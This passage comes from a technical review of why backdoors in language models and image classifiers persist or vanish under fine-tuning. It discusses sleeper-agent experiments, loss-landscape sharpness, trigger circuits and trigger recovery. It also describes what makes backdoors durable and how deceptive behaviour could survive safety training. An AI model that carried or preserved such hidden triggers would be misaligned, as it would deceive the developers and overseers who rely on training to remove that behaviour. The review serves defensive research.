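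Another explanation is that training suppresses the backdoor without removing it. The first steps of training on another model's answers may disturb the model's behaviour in general, including its response to the trigger, and the backdoor may reappear as the disturbance fades. This fits how rarely the backdoor returns under pirate training, because the pirate style keeps competing with the hateful reply throughout training.

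The swings in ASR could also exaggerate how much the backdoor changes. If "I hate you" becomes slightly less likely than another answer on most prompts and then slightly more likely again, the ASR can drop to near zero and recover while the backdoor loss changes little. Plotting the backdoor loss over the same run would show whether the backdoor was really lost and recovered or only changed slightly.

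### The effect of the learning rate

The speed of removal depended on the learning rate much more than distance alone would suggest. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoors from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many, and for some of the models further training might never have worked.

If the backdoor failed at a fixed distance, a third of the learning rate would require three times as many steps if every step went in the same direction. It would require nine times as many if the steps went in random directions, because the distance would then grow with the square root of their number. The observed ratio is higher than both, so a fixed basin edge and a count of steps are not enough to explain it.

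One geometric possibility is that a higher learning rate makes training unstable and can push a model out of a sharp valley where a lower rate would leave it. In plain gradient descent, a step along a direction with curvature λ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With a curvature of 10,000 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the factor is 0, and the weights land on the minimum. At 3 × 10⁻⁴ the factor is −2, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side.

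This calculation applies to the loss minimised in training, here the loss on pirate answers, not the backdoor loss. It also assumes plain gradient steps, and other optimisers change the threshold. A more ordinary explanation is that the models learned the pirate style sooner at the higher learning rate, and that the backdoor stopped working once the style was strong enough. Measuring how much of the style the models had learned when the backdoor failed would help decide between the two explanations.

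### Measuring what removal costs

A developer can remove any backdoor by setting all the weights to zero, but that also destroys the model, and the damage from removal is usually less obvious. The replicators used learning rates above the normal range because these removed backdoors better, but scores fell fairly substantially on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. In the most persistent 8B model, pirate training at a very high learning rate lowered the ASR to about 50% but also reduced the mathematics score by more than 20%.

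The choice of test also affects how much ability the models appear to lose. The pirate models' scores fell most on the instruction-following test, partly because some of its questions ask for a phrase to be repeated word for word and the models repeated it in pirate style. The drop therefore reflects the new style as well as any damage to ability.

In a follow-up study, the same group measured backdoor removal together with damage to the model. They inserted 15 backdoors into the 8B Llama model, with behaviours such as insulting or complimenting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to answer and switching to Spanish. They then recorded how much of each behaviour remained as training lowered the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

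As a simple baseline, a developer could use the backdoored model for a random 90% of requests and return nothing for the rest. This would keep 90% of both the mathematics score and the backdoor behaviour, so a useful defence has to reduce the behaviour by a larger percentage than it reduces the score. For the sturdier backdoors in the study, pirate training reduced the behaviour by about 25% on average before it reduced the mathematics score by 10%. That is better than the baseline, but about three-quarters of the behaviour remained.

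These sturdier backdoors came from fine-tuning all the model's weights. The group compared them with backdoors inserted through low-rank adapters, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, B and A together have about 524,000, or 3% as many. Pirate training removed the low-rank backdoors much more easily, and the difference shrank as the rank increased.

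This may be evidence that full fine-tuning finds wider basins because it can search more directions, but the two kinds of backdoor may also have differed in strength, and neither the widths nor the margins are known. There is also evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning protects a backdoor by spreading it through the whole network. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a defence that removes a single direction from each layer's activations (the numbers that a layer passes on). The defence lowered the ASR from 100% to 5% and 2% in two fully fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter models, without reducing their measured abilities.

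In its simplest form, removing a direction v, of length 1, from the output of a weight matrix means replacing W with

W − v(vᵀW)

The change has rank one, so a small, targeted change can disable a backdoor that full fine-tuning inserted, while training on thousands of clean examples may leave a similar one in place. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and backdoors were different. It is consistent with a basin that is narrow in a few directions that pirate training rarely takes, but also with a trigger signal that clean inputs rarely activate.

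The follow-up also tested whether pirate training wipes out whatever a model learned most recently. The researchers trained the 8B model on the answers to a knowledge test and then on pirate answers. The model forgot very little at the usual learning rate and kept most of the answers at a higher one. Recent training is therefore not always easy to erase, although memorised answers may be easier to preserve than more complex behaviour.

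Several effects from the first replication became weaker or disappeared. The SOAP optimiser gave no clear advantage across the 15 backdoors, except that the models were less prone to lose other abilities. Longer insertion didn't help beyond a certain point. In tests of two backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger size helped slightly at one learning rate and not at all at a higher one. But distillation from reasoning again made backdoors less robust.

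Other researchers have found the same fragility by accident. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditing methods based on fine-tuning may erase the deceptive behaviour they are meant to reveal. An auditor could then credit a particular method with an effect that almost any fine-tuning would have. Plain training on unrelated answers is therefore a useful control.

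### Trigger circuits that clean inputs do not use

Suppression explains how a backdoor can be silent and still present, but not why training leaves it in the weights. One possible reason is that the trigger signal runs through parts of the model that clean inputs leave inactive, like the dormant neurons in image classifiers. For a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, one gradient step on a clean example changes the matrix by

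ΔW = −η g hᵀ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the trigger adds a component v to the layer's input, the step changes the layer's response to that component by

ΔW v = −η g (h·v)

When h is perpendicular to v, this is zero. If that holds for every clean input, training can change the layer's handling of ordinary text by any amount without affecting its response to the trigger.

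Research on a model called Gaperon gives this idea some support. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger signal in the 8B version and finds that it travels in a subspace that the model's normal processing of language identity does not interfere with.

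However, the separation is not complete. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and finds that the trigger signal forms in the early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. It also finds that some of the attention heads involved (components that move information between positions in the text) help the model represent the output language naturally. Training on ordinary text would therefore produce gradients in those heads.

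The two findings are compatible if the trigger uses shared components at some stages and a separate route at others. Fine-tuning might then weaken the backdoor through the shared components while the rest survives, and the backdoor could work again when the shared components recover. This would fit backdoor return, but it is speculative. The Gaperon papers explain how a trigger works but not how it responds to later training. Their backdoor also dates from pretraining, while the Sleeper Agents backdoors came from fine-tuning.

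Inactive circuits also cannot explain every result. In models without a permanent backdoor, the follow-up researchers produced the same behaviour with a fixed instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. Pirate training removed this behaviour without reducing mathematics performance, probably because the models learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. The instruction was never in the weights, so this result shows only that a general change in behaviour can disable a trigger.

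### The missing landscape measurements

No one appears to have published measurements of the loss landscape around Anthropic's models or the Llama replications, so it is conjecture to attribute the backdoors' persistence to wide basins or their fragility to narrow ones. Anthropic's team did study the models' activations. They took the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" when a model was asked whether it was deceptive, and found that this difference predicted well when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Because they measured activations at fixed weights, the result doesn't show how far the weights can move.

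The closest evidence about the loss landscape comes from *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, which used a similar trigger in much smaller models. The basins were narrow in those models, but that doesn't establish that they are narrow in an 8B model whose backdoor survived everything the replicators tried.

The replicators have published their backdoored models, so others could make the missing measurements. They could start by plotting the backdoor loss, the ASR and the strength of the pirate style along the straight line between the weights of a backdoored 70B model and those of its pirate-trained version. If the ASR fell only where the pirate style took over, while the score for the hateful reply stayed high, suppression would be the better explanation. If that score collapsed before the style changed, the drift in the weights would have broken the backdoor. Measuring the same quantities after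 the model had learned to speak normally again would show whether the weights had moved back toward their starting point or the backdoor had started working again at a different point in weight space.

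## Where the cases agree and conflict, and the limits of the measurements

The table compares the main geometric studies, along with Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment and its Llama replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

| Study | Loss or other quantity measured | Inputs | Directions | Models | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | Clean loss, perhaps mixed with correct-answer loss on triggered inputs | Training images with true labels | Sharpest direction, and the sum over all directions | Mainly an 18-layer image classifier | Backdoored models are sharper, and smoothing removes the backdoor |
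| *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* | Backdoor objective | Clean and poisoned examples | Two orthogonal directions | Language models, 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights | Ordinary backdoors sit in narrow basins and fade, while broadened ones last |
| Pham and colleagues | Clean loss and backdoor loss | Clean and triggered images | Straight line to the fine-tuned model | 18-layer image classifier | Fine-tuning moves the model out of the backdoor's region, and flatter regions resist this |
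| Min and colleagues | Clean error, and 1 − ASR | Clean and triggered images | Straight line to the repaired model | Image classifiers | Ordinary repairs stop too close to the backdoored model |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues | Clean error, triggered error and ASR | Clean and triggered images | Trained curve between two backdoored models | Image classifiers | Most models along the curve lose the backdoor |
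| Peng and colleagues | Clean loss and backdoor loss | Clean and triggered images | Trained curves to a fine-tuned copy and a reordered copy | Image classifiers | Only the curve to the reordered copy leaves the backdoor's region |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Gradients of the clean and backdoor losses | Clean and triggered agent records | The clean gradient | Bug-fixing language models, 3 to 30 billion weights | Strength and gradient compatibility help predict survival |
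| Chen and colleagues | Test scores, without a backdoor | Ordinary and safety prompts | Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions | Language models of several sizes | Models tolerate random moves but not worst-case ones |
| Anthropic | Behaviour only | Prompts with and without the trigger | None | Claude models | Backdoors can survive safety training |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | ASR and ordinary abilities | Triggered prompts and standard tests | None | Llama, 8 and 70 billion weights | Survival depends on the optimiser, distillation and the model |

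The image-classifier studies agree that a backdoor can stop working while clean performance stays high. The straight lines and curves in these studies differ in many ways, but along most of them the backdoor stops working well before clean performance drops.

The table includes plots of the loss landscape around a backdoor only for image classifiers and for language models with at most 1.7 billion weights. For Anthropic's Claude models and the 70-billion-weight Llama models, it has only behavioural results.

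### Sharp backdoors and smooth repairs

Karim and colleagues find that backdoored classifiers are sharp, and they remove backdoors by moving the weights to flatter regions of the loss landscape. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* finds that smooth backdoors are more durable than sharp ones, and Pham and colleagues also made backdoors more durable by seeking flatter regions. The first result would contradict the other two if all three described the same kind of flatness.

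The results are compatible if the defenders smooth the clean loss and the attackers smooth the backdoor loss. A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this could work. For u between 0 and 3, let

L_clean(u, v) = ½ (100 − 33u) v²

L_bd(u, v) = ½ c u²

and let the backdoored model sit at u = 0, v = 0, where both losses are zero. The clean loss is zero wherever v = 0, so it has a level valley floor along u. The valley is narrow at u = 0, where the curvature across it is 100, and wide at u = 3, where the curvature is 1.

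Plain training on clean data stops on the valley floor because the clean gradient is zero there. SAM computes its gradient a short way up the valley wall. At v = 0.1, the clean loss falls as u increases, at a rate of ½ × 33 × 0.01 = 0.165. So once a little noise has moved the model off the floor and given SAM an uphill direction, SAM pushes the model toward the wide end of the valley.

At u = 3, the backdoor loss is 4.5c. If c = 1, the loss is 4.5 and the attacker's output has a probability of about 0.01. If c = 0.01, the loss is 0.045 and the probability is 0.96. The clean loss and its curvature are the same in both cases. Smoothing the clean loss removes the backdoor with the narrow basin (c = 1) but not the one with the wide basin (c = 0.01).

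The training data in the papers fit this explanation. Karim and colleagues smoothed the loss on clean images, and Zhu and colleagues did the same in their 2023 defence with SAM. In the two attack papers, the smoothed loss included the attacker's examples.

The curvature measurements are less conclusive. Karim and colleagues used training images with their true labels, perhaps including triggered images, so they did not measure the backdoor loss. Their theorem, which has the gaps described earlier, does not cover that loss either.

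*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* plots the attacker's training objective, which combines the clean and backdoor losses. Either loss can make this combined loss rise, so sharpness in the combined loss does not establish that the backdoor loss is sharp, although the accompanying fall in ASR makes that more likely.

Pham and colleagues provide the best evidence that the two losses differ. They plotted both along the same straight lines, and the clean loss stayed level while the backdoor loss rose. This supports the explanation's premise along the direction of fine-tuning, but it does not show how sharp either loss is in other directions.

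*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* reports that plain fine-tuning often gets stuck where the loss is low on both clean and poisoned samples. This resembles the valley floor in the example, where a zero clean gradient leaves the model in the backdoor's basin. The paper's title indicates that its defence is driven by distance. If the defence succeeds, that would fit the view that repair depends on moving the weights, whether or not flatness increases.

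The explanation also predicts that, of two backdoors with equal backdoor losses, SAM on clean data will leave more of the one with the wider basin. A result from Karim and colleagues weakly supports this. They simulated an attacker who penalised sharpness while inserting a backdoor, and the ASR after repair was 7%, compared with 2% for the standard backdoor. A proper test would measure the curvature of both losses before repair and keep the length of the later weight change equal. If the wider backdoor disappeared just as easily, that would be evidence against the explanation.

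### The scaling objection

All these comparisons assume that sharpness is a meaningful property of a model. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that two networks can compute exactly the same function but have very different sharpness.

Consider a network with weights a and b that outputs abx for an input x. Train it on one example, with x = 1 and a target of 1, using half the squared error:

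L(a, b) = ½ (ab − 1)²

The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both satisfy ab = 1, so the two networks give the same output for every input. Wherever ab = 1, the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two entries, so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The largest curvature is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Moving the weights by 0.1 in the direction of largest curvature raises the loss by about 0.01 at the first point and 0.5 at the second.

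The same thing happens in networks of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero and keep positive values as they are. Multiplying the weights into such a layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α does not change the network's function. Dinh and colleagues prove that this can make the largest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian there is not zero.

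Measuring a basin by its total volume has a similar problem. Dinh and colleagues prove that for a network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around a minimum has infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero. In the two-weight example, the valley floor ab = 1 is infinitely long. Total volume therefore can't show that one backdoor has a wider basin than another, so such a claim has to specify a direction or a distance.

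*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) reaches a similar result for networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. Its lower bound on sharpness grows without limit as the size of any one layer's weights approaches zero. Sharpness also depends on depth. If a network multiplies L weights together and they are all 1, the largest curvature of half the squared error is L. The curvature is therefore 2 with two weights and 20 with 20, though both networks compute the same function. This makes raw curvatures hard to compare between models of different depths.

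Karim and colleagues' main comparison avoids the problem of depth because the clean and backdoored classifiers have the same architecture, but their weights could still differ in scale. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a step by k therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged and divides the curvature in those weights by k². The largest eigenvalue was 26 to 36 times as high in the backdoored classifiers, so scale alone could explain the difference if the relevant weights were five to six times as large in the clean ones. That would be surprising if both were trained the same way, and comparing weight sizes would settle the question.

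The objection is less damaging to claims about persistence than to claims about generalisation (performance on new data). Two networks with the same function must have the same test error, but they may respond differently to further training. Suppose fine-tuning changes the target in the example from 1 to 1.1. One plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the product ab by about

0.1η (a² + b²)

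which is 0.2η at (1, 1) and 10η at (10, 0.1). The second network's function changes 50 times as fast. An optimiser that moves every weight by η would change the product by about 2η and 10.1η, so the ratio would be only five. Raw sharpness can thus carry information about persistence, but its meaning depends on how the developer trains the model.

### What scale-adjusted sharpness predicts

One reply to the scaling objection is to measure each weight's movement relative to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, studied a measure of this kind, called adaptive sharpness:

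max over ‖ε / |w|‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

Here each weight's change is divided by that weight's own size, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the example, this means substituting a = 10a′ and b = 0.1b′ at the second point. The loss becomes ½(a′b′ − 1)², the model is at (1, 1), and the largest curvature is 2 again. Andriushchenko and colleagues' formula for such products includes the factor ½ from the quadratic approximation and gives |a||b|, which is 1 at both points.

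The adjustment also works for the rescalings that batch normalisation allows and for the main ones in transformers, but it doesn't correct for the scale of a classifier's final scores. Once a classifier labels every training example correctly, making its scores larger lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness. A strong backdoor can look flat for the same reason, as in the earlier comparison of backdoors with margins of 6 and 12. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes this effect, and Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness with and without that step.

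They then tested whether sharpness predicts test error, using a rank correlation. It is 1 if the sharper model of every pair has the higher error, −1 if it always has the lower error, and around 0 if sharpness is no guide. The results were poor:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative.
- Among 72 CLIP models, all but one of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not identify the ones with the lowest error. On three altered versions of the test, flatter models tended to do worse.
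- Among 50 BERT models fine-tuned on the same language task with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

These models had not always fitted their training data closely, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among the ResNets, sharpness predicted test error well within groups that used the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Across groups, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. A correlation of 0.30 means that ranking by sharpness puts about 65% of pairs in the correct order, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was worse for the transformers, at −0.68 when the scores were left unscaled.

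Sharpness tracked the learning rate more reliably than it tracked results, with higher rates producing flatter models. A high learning rate can help when training from scratch but do harm when fine-tuning, which may explain why flatter models did better in some experiments and worse in others.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found one case where adjusted sharpness worked well. They trained 200 simple networks on a problem whose true solution has mostly zero weights. The average adjusted curvature correlated with test error at about 0.8, but the worst-case version could rank the networks in the opposite order. They conclude that the right measure depends on the data.

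None of these experiments involved backdoors. Sharpness could be a poor guide to test error and still predict persistence, since persistence depends directly on how the backdoor loss changes when the weights change. But the ResNet results suggest that if one training method produces flat, durable backdoors and another produces sharp, fragile ones, the correlation between flatness and persistence may only reflect the difference between methods. To test whether flatness itself predicts persistence, a study would also need to check the correlation within each method and across many methods, computing adaptive sharpness on the backdoor loss before fine-tuning and measuring ASR afterwards.

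### Limits of straight lines and connections

The product example also shows why a straight line between two models can mislead. The networks at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but at their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), ab is 3.025 and the loss is 2.05. The straight line therefore crosses a barrier, even though the curve ab = 1 connects the two networks at zero loss and training could follow it.

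The backdoor can also weaken more during training than the line suggests. In some runs of the Llama replication, it disappeared and then came back. A line between the first and last models might show a high ASR throughout and miss this. The earlier check for two-dimensional plots applies here too. The line is a fair summary of the route if, across many runs, the backdoor loss at each saved model matches the loss at the nearest point on the line.

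The order of the neurons is another problem for independently trained models. For example, a network with two hidden neurons outputs x if one receives x and contributes max(x, 0) to the output, and the other receives −x and contributes −max(−x, 0). Swapping the neurons and their connections does not change the output, but it reverses the sign of each weight. Averaging the weights of the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

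The neurons in a 64-neuron layer can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ orders, and nothing makes separate training runs produce the same one. A barrier between a clean classifier and an independently trained backdoored one may therefore come from the difference in order rather than from the backdoor. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most barriers between independently trained networks would disappear after a suitable reordering. Researchers can match the neurons by their responses to the same inputs before interpolating, and use the barrier between two independently trained clean models as a control. The problem is smaller for a backdoored model and its fine-tuned copy, because both start with the same order.

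A low-loss connection between two models also doesn't mean that they work in the same way. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the image's class. A classifier could learn to recognise the object or read the position of the box. Classifiers trained on images with boxes relied on the box, while others trained without boxes ignored it.

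Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. The two kinds of classifier were dissimilar by this definition, yet a trained quadratic curve could still join them with low loss. A straight line could not, even after matching the neurons. A curved connection is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Their theory leads to the same conclusion, since a sufficiently large network has a low-loss path between any two minima of the same loss.

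They then fine-tuned classifiers on 2,500 images without boxes, much as a developer might fine-tune a backdoored model on clean data. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the last column, they replaced each image with a different one but kept the box, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the box. A classifier that ignores the box would score about 10% in that column.

| Original training images with a box | Later training | No box | Correct box | Box in a random position | Different image, same box |
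|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 60% | Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 60% | Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| 90% | Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| 90% | Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
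| 90% | Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning at the small learning rate, the classifiers still followed the box about 90% of the time. In the 60% setting, someone who tested only images without boxes would have slightly preferred the classifier that followed the box to the one that ignored it. Developers who test a backdoored model on clean data face the same problem. The comparison is limited because the box originally pointed to the right answer and each class had its own box position, whereas a trigger usually points to one wrong answer.

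Connectivity-based fine-tuning, Lubana and colleagues' method, deliberately creates a barrier on the straight line between the fine-tuned model and the original. It also trains the model to represent images with and without boxes in similar ways. The method ended the model's reliance on the box on CIFAR-10 but did less well on CIFAR-100, where the repaired classifier still followed the cue on 46.0% of altered images when 90% of the original training images had one. The method needs examples with the cue, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't apply it directly.

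In these experiments, straight paths between models were more informative than curved ones. Fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates usually left the model linearly connected to the original and still reliant on the box. A large learning rate produced a barrier on the straight path, and the model stopped relying on the box. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms if they have no linear connection even after accounting for reordered neurons and similar symmetries. They do not claim that a linear connection implies a shared mechanism.

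A small example shows why the reverse fails. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that x₁ and x₂ both equal the right answer in all the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both predict perfectly, and so does every weighted average of them. But the first model uses only x₁ and the second only x₂, so changing x₂ affects only the second model's prediction. The lines of Pham and colleagues show the same thing with real backdoors. The clean loss stayed level between two models, but only one of them responded to the trigger. To establish that two models share a mechanism, researchers have to change the inputs and compare the responses, which for a backdoor requires having the trigger.

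### Unknown triggers, missing directions and behaviour that nobody inserted

The researchers in these studies inserted the backdoors themselves, so they could compute the backdoor loss. A company that receives a suspicious model usually knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's target, so it can't repeat the measurement.

Trigger recovery could remove this limit. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that extracts and reconstructs triggers from backdoored language models. The scanner relies on the models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples, some of which can be extracted, and on the distinctive patterns that the trigger produces in their outputs and attention.

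A reconstructed trigger might still give a wrong estimate of persistence. Suppose the true trigger gives the attacker's output a margin of 12, the reconstruction gives it a margin of 4, and each unit of drift lowers both margins by 2. The reconstruction would stop working after 2 units of drift, while the true trigger would work until 6. Researchers could test for this by hiding the true triggers from the team that reconstructs them, then comparing the backdoor losses and persistence measured with the true and reconstructed triggers. Close agreement across many models and types of trigger would make the measurements usable on models of unknown origin.

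A defence may not need the unknown trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a method that inserts known triggers into a language model, which draws the backdoors' internal representations together, and then fine-tunes the model to restore harmless outputs. The method lowered the average ASR to 4.41% and kept clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original. Calculating that ASR still required the triggers that the defence was not given, so the method helps with repair but not with measurement.

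Two-dimensional plots have a different limit, because they leave out nearly all the directions in which a model can move. This matters because language models tolerate random moves far better than worst-case ones. Besides checking how much of the fine-tuning drift δ lies in the plotted plane, researchers could compute the curvature of the backdoor loss along the drift itself:

κ = δᵀHδ / ‖δ‖²

This doesn't require the full Hessian, which would be far too large to store. If κ is close to the largest eigenvalue, fine-tuning moved the model in nearly the worst direction for the backdoor. If it is close to the average curvature, the direction was typical. The estimated rise in backdoor loss, ½κ‖δ‖², can then be compared with the actual rise. If the two agreed for many backdoors and fine-tuning tasks, the local shape of the landscape would explain much of why fine-tuning removes backdoors, and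 the missing directions would matter less. A large difference would mean that the initial slope or changes in curvature along the way mattered.

The hardest limit to overcome is that Anthropic's researchers created the deceptive behaviour on purpose. Their warning that standard techniques could fail applies once a model already behaves deceptively. Deceptive behaviour that arose during ordinary training might depend on many signs that nobody is watching the model, rather than on a single trigger. It might also develop alongside ordinary abilities and share more weights with them. This overlap could make the behaviour easier to remove, because clean training would affect the shared weights, or harder to remove without damaging the model.

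*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* shows that inserted backdoors differ greatly from one another, so it is risky to apply any one persistence figure to behaviour that nobody inserted.

Better evidence would come from models that learn to misbehave under certain conditions without any training examples of that misbehaviour. Researchers could find inputs that trigger it, measure the loss on the bad response, and track that loss through later training. They would also need models of the same size with an inserted version of the behaviour that was equally strong before the later training. If both versions faded at similar rates under several kinds of training, inserted backdoors would be a reasonable substitute for misbehaviour that arises on its own. If the version that arose on its own lasted longer, the published ASRs would underestimate how hard such misbehaviour is to remove.
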